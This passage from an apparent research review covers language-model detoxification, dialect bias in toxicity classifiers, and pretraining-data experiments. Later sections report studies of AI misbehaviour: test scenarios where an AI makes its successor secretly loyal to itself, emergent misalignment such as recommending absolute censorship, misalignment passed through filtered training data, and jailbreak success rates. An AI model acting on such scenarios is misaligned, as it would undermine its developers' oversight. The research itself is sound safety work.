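Human raters found a smaller improvement than the classifier measured. They judged the DExperts continuation less toxic than GPT-2's only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. Part of the difference arises because raters compared single continuations, most of which were probably harmless in both models, while the toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25.

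### Self-debiasing

Self-debiasing, the most consistent of the five methods that Meade and colleagues compared on stereotypes, needs no toxic or harmless examples. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, run the model twice at each step, once on the ordinary prompt x and once on the same prompt after a sentence announcing that the text contains, for instance, a threat. For each word w, the method computes

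Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | x with the announcement)

If Δ is negative, the method multiplies the word's ordinary probability by e^(λΔ), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. For example, if a word's probability is 0.05 normally and 0.15 after the announcement, Δ is −0.10, so with λ = 10 the method multiplies its ordinary probability by about 0.37.

With λ = 10, the share of GPT2-XL continuations that Perspective classed as toxic fell from 61% to 46% on 1,225 especially provocative prompts, and perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed. With λ = 100, the share fell to 30%, but perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.4.

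Self-debiasing relies on the model's own ability to recognise toxic text. Schick and colleagues tested that ability by asking models whether a text contained, for example, a threat or rude language, and comparing the answers with Perspective's labels. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, while GPT2-XL was right 73% of the time and T5, with 11 billion parameters, 87%. They also suspect that RoBERTa benefited more from self-debiasing than BERT, a similar model, because its training data contained more biased text. Removing all abuse from the training data might therefore make self-debiasing less effective.

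### Preference training

Today's developers mostly detoxify assistants with preference training. Lee and colleagues needed pairs of harmless and toxic continuations for this, and created 24,576 of them by letting GPT2-medium continue Wikipedia sentences normally and then again with PPLM steering it towards abuse. DPO, the training method they used, minimises

−log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the harmless continuation's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original, and N is the same ratio for the toxic continuation. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training responds to changes in the two ratios. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.29 when the harmless continuation is 1.5 times as likely as it was under the original model and the toxic continuation is half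 as likely.

DPO training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, a slightly larger drop than subtracting the toxicity direction had produced, with a similar rise in perplexity. The trained model still contained the vectors that promote abusive words, but it used them less. In every layer of GPT2-medium, a block of the network stores 4,096 pairs of vectors. The first vector in each pair acts as a detector. When the model's activation points in roughly the same direction as the detector, the block adds the second vector to the activation. Some of these second vectors promote insults. After DPO, the activations triggered their detectors less. The researchers think this may be because DPO discourages large departures from the original model, which favors many tiny changes over removing anything. Anyone who can edit or retrain a model's weights can reverse this kind of suppression.

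Their measurement also illustrates what Hartmann and colleagues call circular evaluation. The classifier that steered PPLM was trained on a Jigsaw toxicity dataset, and the output was then scored with Jigsaw's Perspective. If the classifier and Perspective both mistake some kind of harmless text for toxic text, PPLM steers the model away from it and the toxicity score improves.

### Automatic scores and human judgment

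Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, examined how misleading such scores can be. They used Perspective to remove documents above a chosen toxicity score from C4, a large web corpus, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They also filtered outputs with a separate classifier. The model wrote up to four continuations and stopped at the first one classified as non-toxic.

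| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per model. Their average ratings roughly matched Perspective's, so the methods reduced abuse. But the raters disagreed with Perspective about the continuations it still scored above 0.75, and after strong detoxification they judged most of these non-toxic.

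The rarity of abusive output explains much of this, as the rarity of harmful documents does when a filter searches a corpus. If detoxification leaves only 20 abusive continuations in 10,000 and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it flags about 100 harmless continuations and at most 20 abusive ones. Lowering the score further mostly means removing the kinds of harmless text that the classifier gets wrong. Welbl and colleagues found, for example, that 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 in the model with the strictest training filter contained the word "gay".

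Schick and colleagues also found a gap between classifier and human ratings, but it did not grow after self-debiasing. Perspective classified 69% of GPT2-XL's continuations of 100 provocative prompts as toxic before self-debiasing and 31% afterwards. Human raters judged 39% and 20% to be toxic. Perspective overestimated the amount of toxic text, but both measures showed that self-debiasing reduced it by about half.

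Raters found the detoxified models' text about as grammatical and comprehensible as the standard model's, but filtering the training data made prediction worse. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, the strictest filter reduced accuracy from 50% to 35%. On held-out web text, the filtered model was only about as good as an unfiltered one a third of its size. Its prediction loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. Some of this decline may come from losing more than three quarters of the corpus, regardless of what the discarded documents contained, although the researchers saw no sign that the model had overfitted the remainder.

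The filtered model was also slightly worse at recognising abuse. A classifier trained on its internal activations had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the standard model.

### African American English and identity terms

Detoxification is supposed to raise a model's loss on insults. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, asked whether it also affects harmless text by or about minorities. They tested four methods on GPT2-medium: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and an output filter that chose the least toxic of ten continuations. All four used toxicity labels from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments.

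The researchers first measured perplexity on three sets of harmless tweets: one in African American English, one with the same messages in what they call White-Aligned English, and one of 1,000 tweets with identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". They left the output filter out of this test because it does not alter the model's probabilities. The other three methods all raised perplexity somewhat on White-Aligned English and much more on the other two sets. PPLM raised it by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms.

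Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between dialects. Before any intervention, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi at high strength, it was almost 400 times as high. This ratio is an inflated measure of the practical damage, because a few words with near-zero probability can raise perplexity enormously. At GeDi's default setting, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the researchers had to use a much weaker setting for their main comparison.

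The human ratings are easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in White-Aligned English, and had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The raters found all the detoxified models less toxic, and all except the one with further training less fluent. More than 80% considered GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt. Every measure of quality was worse for prompts in African American English. Relevance dropped most, because the detoxified models tended to change the subject. Raters judged GeDi's continuation the more relevant one half as often for these prompts as for those in White-Aligned English.

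Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the toxicity data. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, so they label harmless comments in the dialect as toxic. Because much abuse is aimed at minorities, words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in toxic comments than in other comments. A model trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the identity terms as signs of toxicity.

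The DExperts formula shows how such an error reaches the output. For example, *finna*, which means "about to" in African American English, might be more common in the comments labelled toxic, so that the anti-expert scores it 1 higher than the expert does. With α = 2, the method would then multiply the word's odds, relative to a word that both models score equally, by e⁻², or about 0.14, in every sentence, including friendly ones.

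The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by repeating the experiment with corrected labels. Part of the damage may have come from applying methods trained on news comments to tweets, which differ in other ways too. Still, plenty of independent evidence shows that toxicity classifiers make these errors. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Jigsaw published the result and held a public competition to find a remedy. Studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective still flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, while missing hatred expressed in polite words. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. Since Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were or what texts they had seen, outsiders can't trace these errors to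 a cause.

Filtering the training data had similar effects in the larger models that Welbl and colleagues studied. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents in C4, and the standard model already predicted it worse than White-Aligned English. Filtering widened that gap and created new ones. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the models trained on filtered data were worse on the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the standard model was best at predicting sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering reduced performance most on those sentences.

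An output filter can hide the same bias from this kind of measurement. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the probability of any given document falls to no less than ε times its original value. Spread over n tokens, the loss rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n

per token. A filter that rejected 99% of all texts about female actors would thus add no more than 0.046 per token to the loss on a 100-token document, an increase that is easy to overlook. A large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

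One apparent dialect gap disappeared when people rated toxicity. Even after the strictest training filter, Perspective's toxicity probability was 0.22 for prompts in African American English and 0.14 for White-Aligned prompts. Human raters' average scores were 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Newer models and proposed remedies

All these experiments used models far smaller than current ones, and most tested methods that developers of chat assistants no longer rely on. Detoxification now takes less work to apply. *UniDetox* (2025) describes how to extract detoxifying text from GPT-2 XL once and then train other models on it. The same text lowered toxicity in OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B more than DExperts did, without separate tuning for each model. Oddly, ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL also detoxified the other models somewhat, so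 some of the benefit may not come from the extraction. Prompting the models for safe output did little to reduce toxicity.

The dialect problem also appears in reward models, which steer preference training much as toxicity classifiers steered PPLM and GeDi. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after translating the prompts and answers into African American English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models were less accurate at picking the better answer in the translated versions, 12 of them significantly so. When the original version of one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model correctly scored a refusal higher. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a number.

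The reward models still preferred mainstream English when the prompt was in African American English. Training on such scores would teach an assistant to avoid the dialect. This finding is less certain, because unnatural translations may have caused the preference. Reward models may penalise odd text, and student raters who spoke the dialect had given earlier output from one of the two translation tools only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, slightly more of the models preferred African American English than preferred the mainstream version. But those texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, which reward models are not built to judge.

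Some evidence also suggests that safety training can help. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares the standard Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that had its safeguards removed. The paper reports that the uncensored model's accuracy on prompts in African American English was only 1% lower, but its answers' readability score was 11% higher, meaning that it used simpler language. The standard model already gave such prompts simpler explanations, and the safeguards seem to have limited this tendency. This result concerns the style of answers and the effect of safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't contradict the finding that biased toxicity labels harm a dialect.

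Most proposed remedies start with the labels. Xu and colleagues suggested better instructions for annotators and training methods that tolerate biased data, but noted that better instructions are expensive and such training methods were still far from reliable. Hartmann and colleagues want classifiers to account for who is speaking, to whom, and what was said before, since a reclaimed slur and an attack may use the same words. They also want scores to show how much annotators disagree.

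None of the current replacements for Perspective meets all the requirements. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so inherits its idea of toxicity. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the developer define harmful text in the prompt, which could in principle exempt reclaimed slurs, but then the results depend on the wording. Giving a classifier the speaker's identity also has a drawback, because someone has to collect and store that information about the people most exposed to abuse.

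## Training experiments with toxic text and text about misbehaving AI

Much of the evidence on detoxification comes from changing a model after training, or from comparing models that differ in several ways at once, as GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 probably do. A stronger design is to train several models from scratch with the same architecture and settings, changing only the training text. Any difference between the models that is larger than the normal variation between training runs must then come from the data.

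These experiments are expensive, so researchers tend to train only a few small models. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 35,000 dollars and trained each version once, so they could not measure how much two runs differ by chance. Filtering also shrinks the corpus. Researchers can separate the effect of removing harmful text from the effect of having less data by replacing what they removed with other text, or by holding the amount of clean text constant and varying only the harmful part.

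### Less toxic output, weaker detection

The largest early study of this kind is by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of two public corpora that differed in age, sources or filtering. For the toxicity experiments they filtered documents by their Perspective scores, as Welbl and colleagues had done. They then fine-tuned each model on two kinds of task, detecting abuse and answering questions. The results for the web corpus C4 were:

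| Documents removed | Corpus left | Toxicity of output, toxic prompts | Toxicity of output, other prompts | Change in abuse detection | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92% | 87.8 | 49.6 | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1 | 40.3 | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3 | 34.8 | −1.6% | −1.2% |
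| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2 | 30.0 | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0 | 19.8 | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter more than halved the toxicity score on non-toxic prompts but worsened performance on both other tasks. Most of the loss in detection came from DynaHate, a deliberately difficult collection of hate speech, where the score on the fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, the score fell by less than a point. All the models received the same fine-tuning for detection, which did not make up for what the filtered models had missed earlier in training.

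Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the loss in question answering may come simply from having less text. But removing the least toxic 8% of documents also left less text, and it improved both tasks (first row of the table), which suggests that the amount of text is not the full explanation. However, they trained each model only once, so a difference of one or two percent could be chance. The steady decline across the thresholds is better evidence than any single comparison.

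The researchers filtered for quality with a classifier of the kind used for Google's PaLM model, which keeps pages that resemble Wikipedia and books. This improved performance on most tasks but also raised their combined measure of toxic output by 7% to 11%. Books may be part of the reason. In the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, books scored well above average for quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual content. However, this doesn't explain why removing the highest-quality documents from C4 also raised toxic output by about 10%.

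Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should use pretraining to make models good at recognising toxicity, and rely on later methods to reduce toxic output. They did not test whether those methods would work better on such a model.

### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They suspected that toxicity is harder to remove when toxic text is rare, because the model may then represent toxicity along a direction that it mostly uses for other features. This overlap between features is called superposition. Training on more toxic text might give toxicity its own direction.

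To measure this, they defined the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. The formula takes the absolute value because two features that point in opposite directions interfere as much as two that point the same way.

Take three features in two dimensions: toxicity, slang and medicine. With directions 120 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. Now suppose that toxicity lies at 0 degrees, slang at 80 and medicine at 100. Toxicity's entanglement falls to 0.17, so removing it barely disturbs the others. But slang and medicine are now only 20 degrees apart, and their entanglement rises to 0.94. Some crowding is unavoidable whenever the number of features N exceeds the number of dimensions M, since at least one feature must then have an entanglement of

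√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

or more. For three features in two dimensions, the formula gives 0.5.

The researchers first trained a toy model with four layers and internal vectors of four numbers. Its training data came from three random processes, each of which produced four distinct sequences, for a total of twelve features. They then cut the amount of data from one process and trained the model ten times at each level. When that process contributed little data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average of the others, about 0.8. This result supports the idea that rare features are badly entangled, but it doesn't show that a common feature gets a direction to itself.

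For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained OLMo models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 constant and trained each version twice. The added text did no visible harm to general knowledge. With total tokens held equal, accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% with 20% 4chan and 31.4% with 25%, though all of these are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The models trained on more 4chan text were also better at judging whether a statement was toxic.

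Linear probes gave modest support for a clearer internal representation. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers trained a probe on every head to separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements, and compared the model trained without 4chan text with the 25% version. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% version. That model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, which mattered more for what followed.

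They then tried to detoxify the models in three ways. The first was a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output. The second was inference-time intervention, which steers the model by shifting the activations of selected attention heads, here the 30 most suitable, while it writes. The third was ordinary post-training with DPO. The researchers used Perspective to rate the output from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from each of two benchmarks, and measured prediction loss on ordinary web text to check for damage.

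| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean data | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean data | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean data | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
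| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. On ToxiGen, weak steering reduced its toxicity score to 16.25, compared with 36.30 for the clean model with the same steering and 41.40 for the clean model without treatment. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and rose with larger shares.

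The size of the benefit depends on the benchmark and on whether the models are compared at the same steering strength or at similar loss. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the 4chan model's by 0.61, even though the 4chan model's toxicity direction was supposed to be less entangled. The same setting may simply have pushed that model's activations further. Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer. The 4chan model's loss with medium steering was 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82, where lower is better), but the clean model did slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts (13.33 against 14.28).

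The DPO result is more convincing because developers use this method in practice, the losses were nearly equal, and the advantage appeared on both benchmarks. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the advantage was much smaller, about two points on each.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for jailbreaks, using 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both the clean model and the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a gap that could be due to chance with 200 requests.

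The paper calls its answer on whether to filter toxic text definitive, which is too strong a claim for two training runs per setting, one model size and one source of abuse. 4chan has a recognisable style, and a model might separate it from C4 more easily than it could separate the milder or more disguised hostility found across the web. The toxicity scores came from Perspective and are subject to its errors, and nobody checked whether steering the 4chan model suppresses harmless text in African American English.

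The treatment also has to stay in place. A company that runs its own chat assistant can keep using steering, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave steering off, or undo the effect of DPO as Lee and colleagues did, and would then have the more toxic model. The case for adding toxic text is therefore weaker for open-weight models than for models that only the developer controls.

### Training without quality filters

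Developers also filter web text because they expect a cleaner corpus to produce a more capable model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, questioned that assumption. They took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared models trained on everything in a sample with models trained on what was left after filtering. Their smallest sample had about 670 million tokens. The five filters were:

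- an English-language filter, which left 28.2% of the text
- a filter for repetitive documents, which left 45.3%
- a filter for documents with too few common English words such as "the" and "of", which left 50.4%
- RefinedWeb, a combination of these and similar rules, which left 13%
- DCLM-Baseline, which adds the removal of duplicates and a quality classifier to RefinedWeb, and left 2.1%

The researchers trained models of different sizes, with many passes over the same text. They judged each model by its average prediction loss on three cleaner collections, including educational web pages. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters than without filtering, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave better results than any of the five filters. This is consistent with the finding by Longpre and colleagues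 that quality filtering helps, because unfiltered text is better only when there is enough computing for the amount of text.

The amount of training needed grows quickly with the size of the sample. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens before the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, and about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues used such crossing points, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, to project that unfiltered text would be the better choice for training on their full collection of 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs at the time, and the projection extrapolates from samples 24,000 times smaller than the full collection.

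Researchers also tested two kinds of deliberately added junk: random strings of letters, and extra web documents with their words in random order. Both hurt small models. Larger models did almost as well with the random strings as without them, and did better with the shuffled documents. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled text gave better results than the original sample, except the one with eight times as much junk as normal text, where the loss was still falling when training stopped. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains *France* and *Paris*, so a model can learn that they are connected.

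False statements are a different matter, and the paper includes a simple model of when removing them helps. Suppose that a share p of the text relevant to a question supports the right answer. A filter keeps a share a of the wrong text and a share b of the right text. It then lowers the loss on that question by

−ln[p + (1 − p) a/b]

Filtering lowers the loss only if the filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong text than of the right text. If half the relevant text is right and the filter is twice as likely to keep right text as wrong text, the loss falls by 0.29. If 90% is right, the same filter lowers the loss by only 0.05. A brief check of Common Crawl suggested that the share of relevant text that is right is usually high. On average, 2.03 of the documents examined for each astronomy exam question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it.

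These results weaken one argument for safety filtering, that removing bad text also makes a model more capable. They also suggest that the harmless documents a filter discards by mistake could become more valuable as computing power grows. They do not show that developers can stop filtering for safety. Mohri and colleagues tested filters for language and quality, measured loss and performance on three sets of easy questions, and did no post-training or measurement of toxic output.

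A safety filter is also meant to make a model worse at a particular subject. The ability to extract knowledge from scrambled documents lowers a large model's prediction loss, but it could undermine such a filter, because a larger model may learn more from the text that the filter misses. The study did not test this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a filter good enough for a small model will be good enough for a large one.

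### Text about how AI behaves

A model might copy more than abuse from its corpus, which also contains novels, news reports and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that is told it is an AI assistant may predict that it will act like the AI in those texts. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of it.

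They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens. For one version, they removed documents containing terms such as "large language models" or "Skynet", or mentioning a robot or other intelligent entity near words like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text. For two other versions, they kept the full corpus and added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of it. These documents describe an AI in a high-stakes situation, which behaves badly in one set and considers the bad option but rejects it in the other.

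The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, an AI that is designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had generated thousands of synthetic documents for each of 2,671 scenarios and held out the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would carry over. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how often they chose the bad action. In the tests after post-training, each question came with an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

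| Training data | Before post-training, matched scenarios | Before, separate scenarios | After post-training, matched scenarios | After, separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Post-training reduced the advantage of removing text about AI from 14 percentage points to 6 on the matched scenarios. Adding stories of good behaviour had a larger effect, which persisted after post-training and also appeared on the separate scenarios. Filtering added little when those stories were included. After post-training, the rate was 7.3% with both methods and 9.3% with the stories alone.

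The stories of bad behaviour made the model slightly worse before post-training, and only on the scenarios they matched. After post-training, that model was better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest this is linked to Li and colleagues' finding that early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to train away. But when Tice and colleagues added the same kind of documents only in the last 1% of training, the model chose badly 73.5% of the time before post-training and 42.6% afterwards, well above the unfiltered model's rate. They have no clear explanation for this.

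Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training gave 9.4% after post-training, almost exactly the same as adding them throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model without training a new one. Fiction featuring admirable AI characters had much less effect than the synthetic documents, perhaps because most of a novel is plot and scenery, or because the situations in the fiction were less like those in the test.

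There are several reasons for caution about the size of these effects. Each question has two options, so random choice gives 50%, and the unfiltered model's 44.7% is closer to random choice than to a consistent preference for misbehaviour. The filter also removed neutral writing about AI, such as a news report on a public discussion of military ethics, so the drop to 30.9% can't be attributed to the loss of negative portrayals alone. Ordinary models can also do about as well without special documents. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 chose the misbehaving option 7.7% and 13.3% of the time on the matched scenarios under the same instruction. The comparison is loose because their pretraining and post-training were different, but it leaves open whether better post-training could have closed much of the gap.

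These changes to the training data reduced capability slightly on average, but unevenly across tests. Across seven benchmarks, the filtered model averaged 48% and the unfiltered one 49%. Adding good examples throughout training lowered the average to 45%, with 11-point drops on a test of elementary science and a test of everyday physical reasoning. Adding them late in training gave an average of 47%.

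Tice and colleagues also tested whether the good behaviour would last through further training. They trained the models on 1.9 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and every model's rate of bad choices stayed roughly the same. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that models drift back towards their pretraining behaviour.

The outcome was very different when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. Such training is known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. It occurred in all four models, and none of the pretraining mixtures consistently protected against it. Pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI had changed one model's default behavior without making it hard to corrupt. After training on the financial advice,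 that model answered a question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

All these experiments assume that a text's harmful influence lies in its meaning, so a good enough reader could find it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found an exception. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numerical, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards.

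Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, were removed from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did.

This works only when the teacher and the student start from the same model, or from models with nearly the same parameters. When the two came from different model families, the trait generally didn't transfer. That suggests the numbers don't contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could decode.

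A short calculation explains why the shared starting point matters. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the parameters into changes in the output on some training input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One step of training the student to match it, with squared error and step size η, moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of that movement with Δ is

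η ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. If the two models start from different parameters, the same change no longer has the same meaning in both, and the argument fails.

The condition limits the danger for ordinary web text, because people wrote most of it. It also makes subliminal transfer an unlikely explanation for the results of Tice and colleagues, who generated their documents with models from other companies and institutes and trained their own models from scratch. The risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on the output of a closely related one, as when an earlier version of an assistant writes training examples for the next. If the earlier version has an unwanted trait, filtering its text for visible signs of that trait may not keep it out of the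 new version. Checking where the data came from and testing the model that produced it would address the problem more directly.

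## Training experiments that leave out dangerous knowledge

Longpre, Tice and their colleagues filtered training text to change how a model behaves, but other researchers filter it to limit what a model knows, mainly about subjects such as virology and weapons. Such a filter is useful only if it removes much of the text on the dangerous subject (the forget domain) and little of the text on subjects the model should still learn (the retain domain).

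### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their weapons classifiers, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmless documents answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones, which answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

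The simplest classifier matched words against a list of dangerous names, and the most expensive had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each document by written rules. Another compared how well two language models predicted a document, one specialised in weapons text and one ordinary. If the specialised model did much better, the document was probably about weapons. Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model. Adding the list of names did not consistently improve results.

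They then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with the filter and one without. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of measurable knowledge that survived was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so a small change in accuracy is a large relative change. Each accuracy figure also has a margin of 0.4 points. If that margin is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 45%.

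At the same threshold, the researchers found no significant drop on any ordinary test, including the chemistry and biology questions most at risk. Mathematics scores were the noisiest, falling at some thresholds and rising at others. The filter removed some of the measured hazardous knowledge but left most of it in place.

Other filters have discarded more harmless data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used had 98% recall but only 44% precision, and that using it removed over 8% of the training data.

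### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Some of that waste comes from discarding whole documents. An article about hydroponic farming may mention *E. coli* once and otherwise be about saving water. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages.

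Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents. The researchers did it in four steps:

1. They started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each active on a recognisable kind of text. Theirs had about 16,000 features from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B.
2. Claude models wrote a description of each feature and picked out the medical ones. After a quality check, 600 remained.
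3. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, by four standard deviations or more. Its neighbours also counted if any medical feature was active on them at all. This rule catches the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
4. Running the autoencoder on the entire corpus would have been too expensive, so they trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the context on both sides, because *virus* may refer to medicine or to computer security.

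Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and removed between 3% and 50% of the tokens. Although the token classifier had an F1 of 0.89 on web pages, compared with 0.94 for a similar classifier for whole documents, token filtering worked better. For the same loss of medical knowledge, it did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

To measure how much filtering hurt the models' ability to predict medical text, the researchers estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. For the largest model trained with placeholders instead of medical tokens, it would need 1/7,000 of the computing that model had used. With document filtering, it would need about 1/30.

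These ratios are large partly because loss falls slowly as computing grows. Suppose that loss is proportional to C^(−β), where C is the amount of computing. A model whose loss is r times the baseline's then has a slowdown of

r^(1/β)

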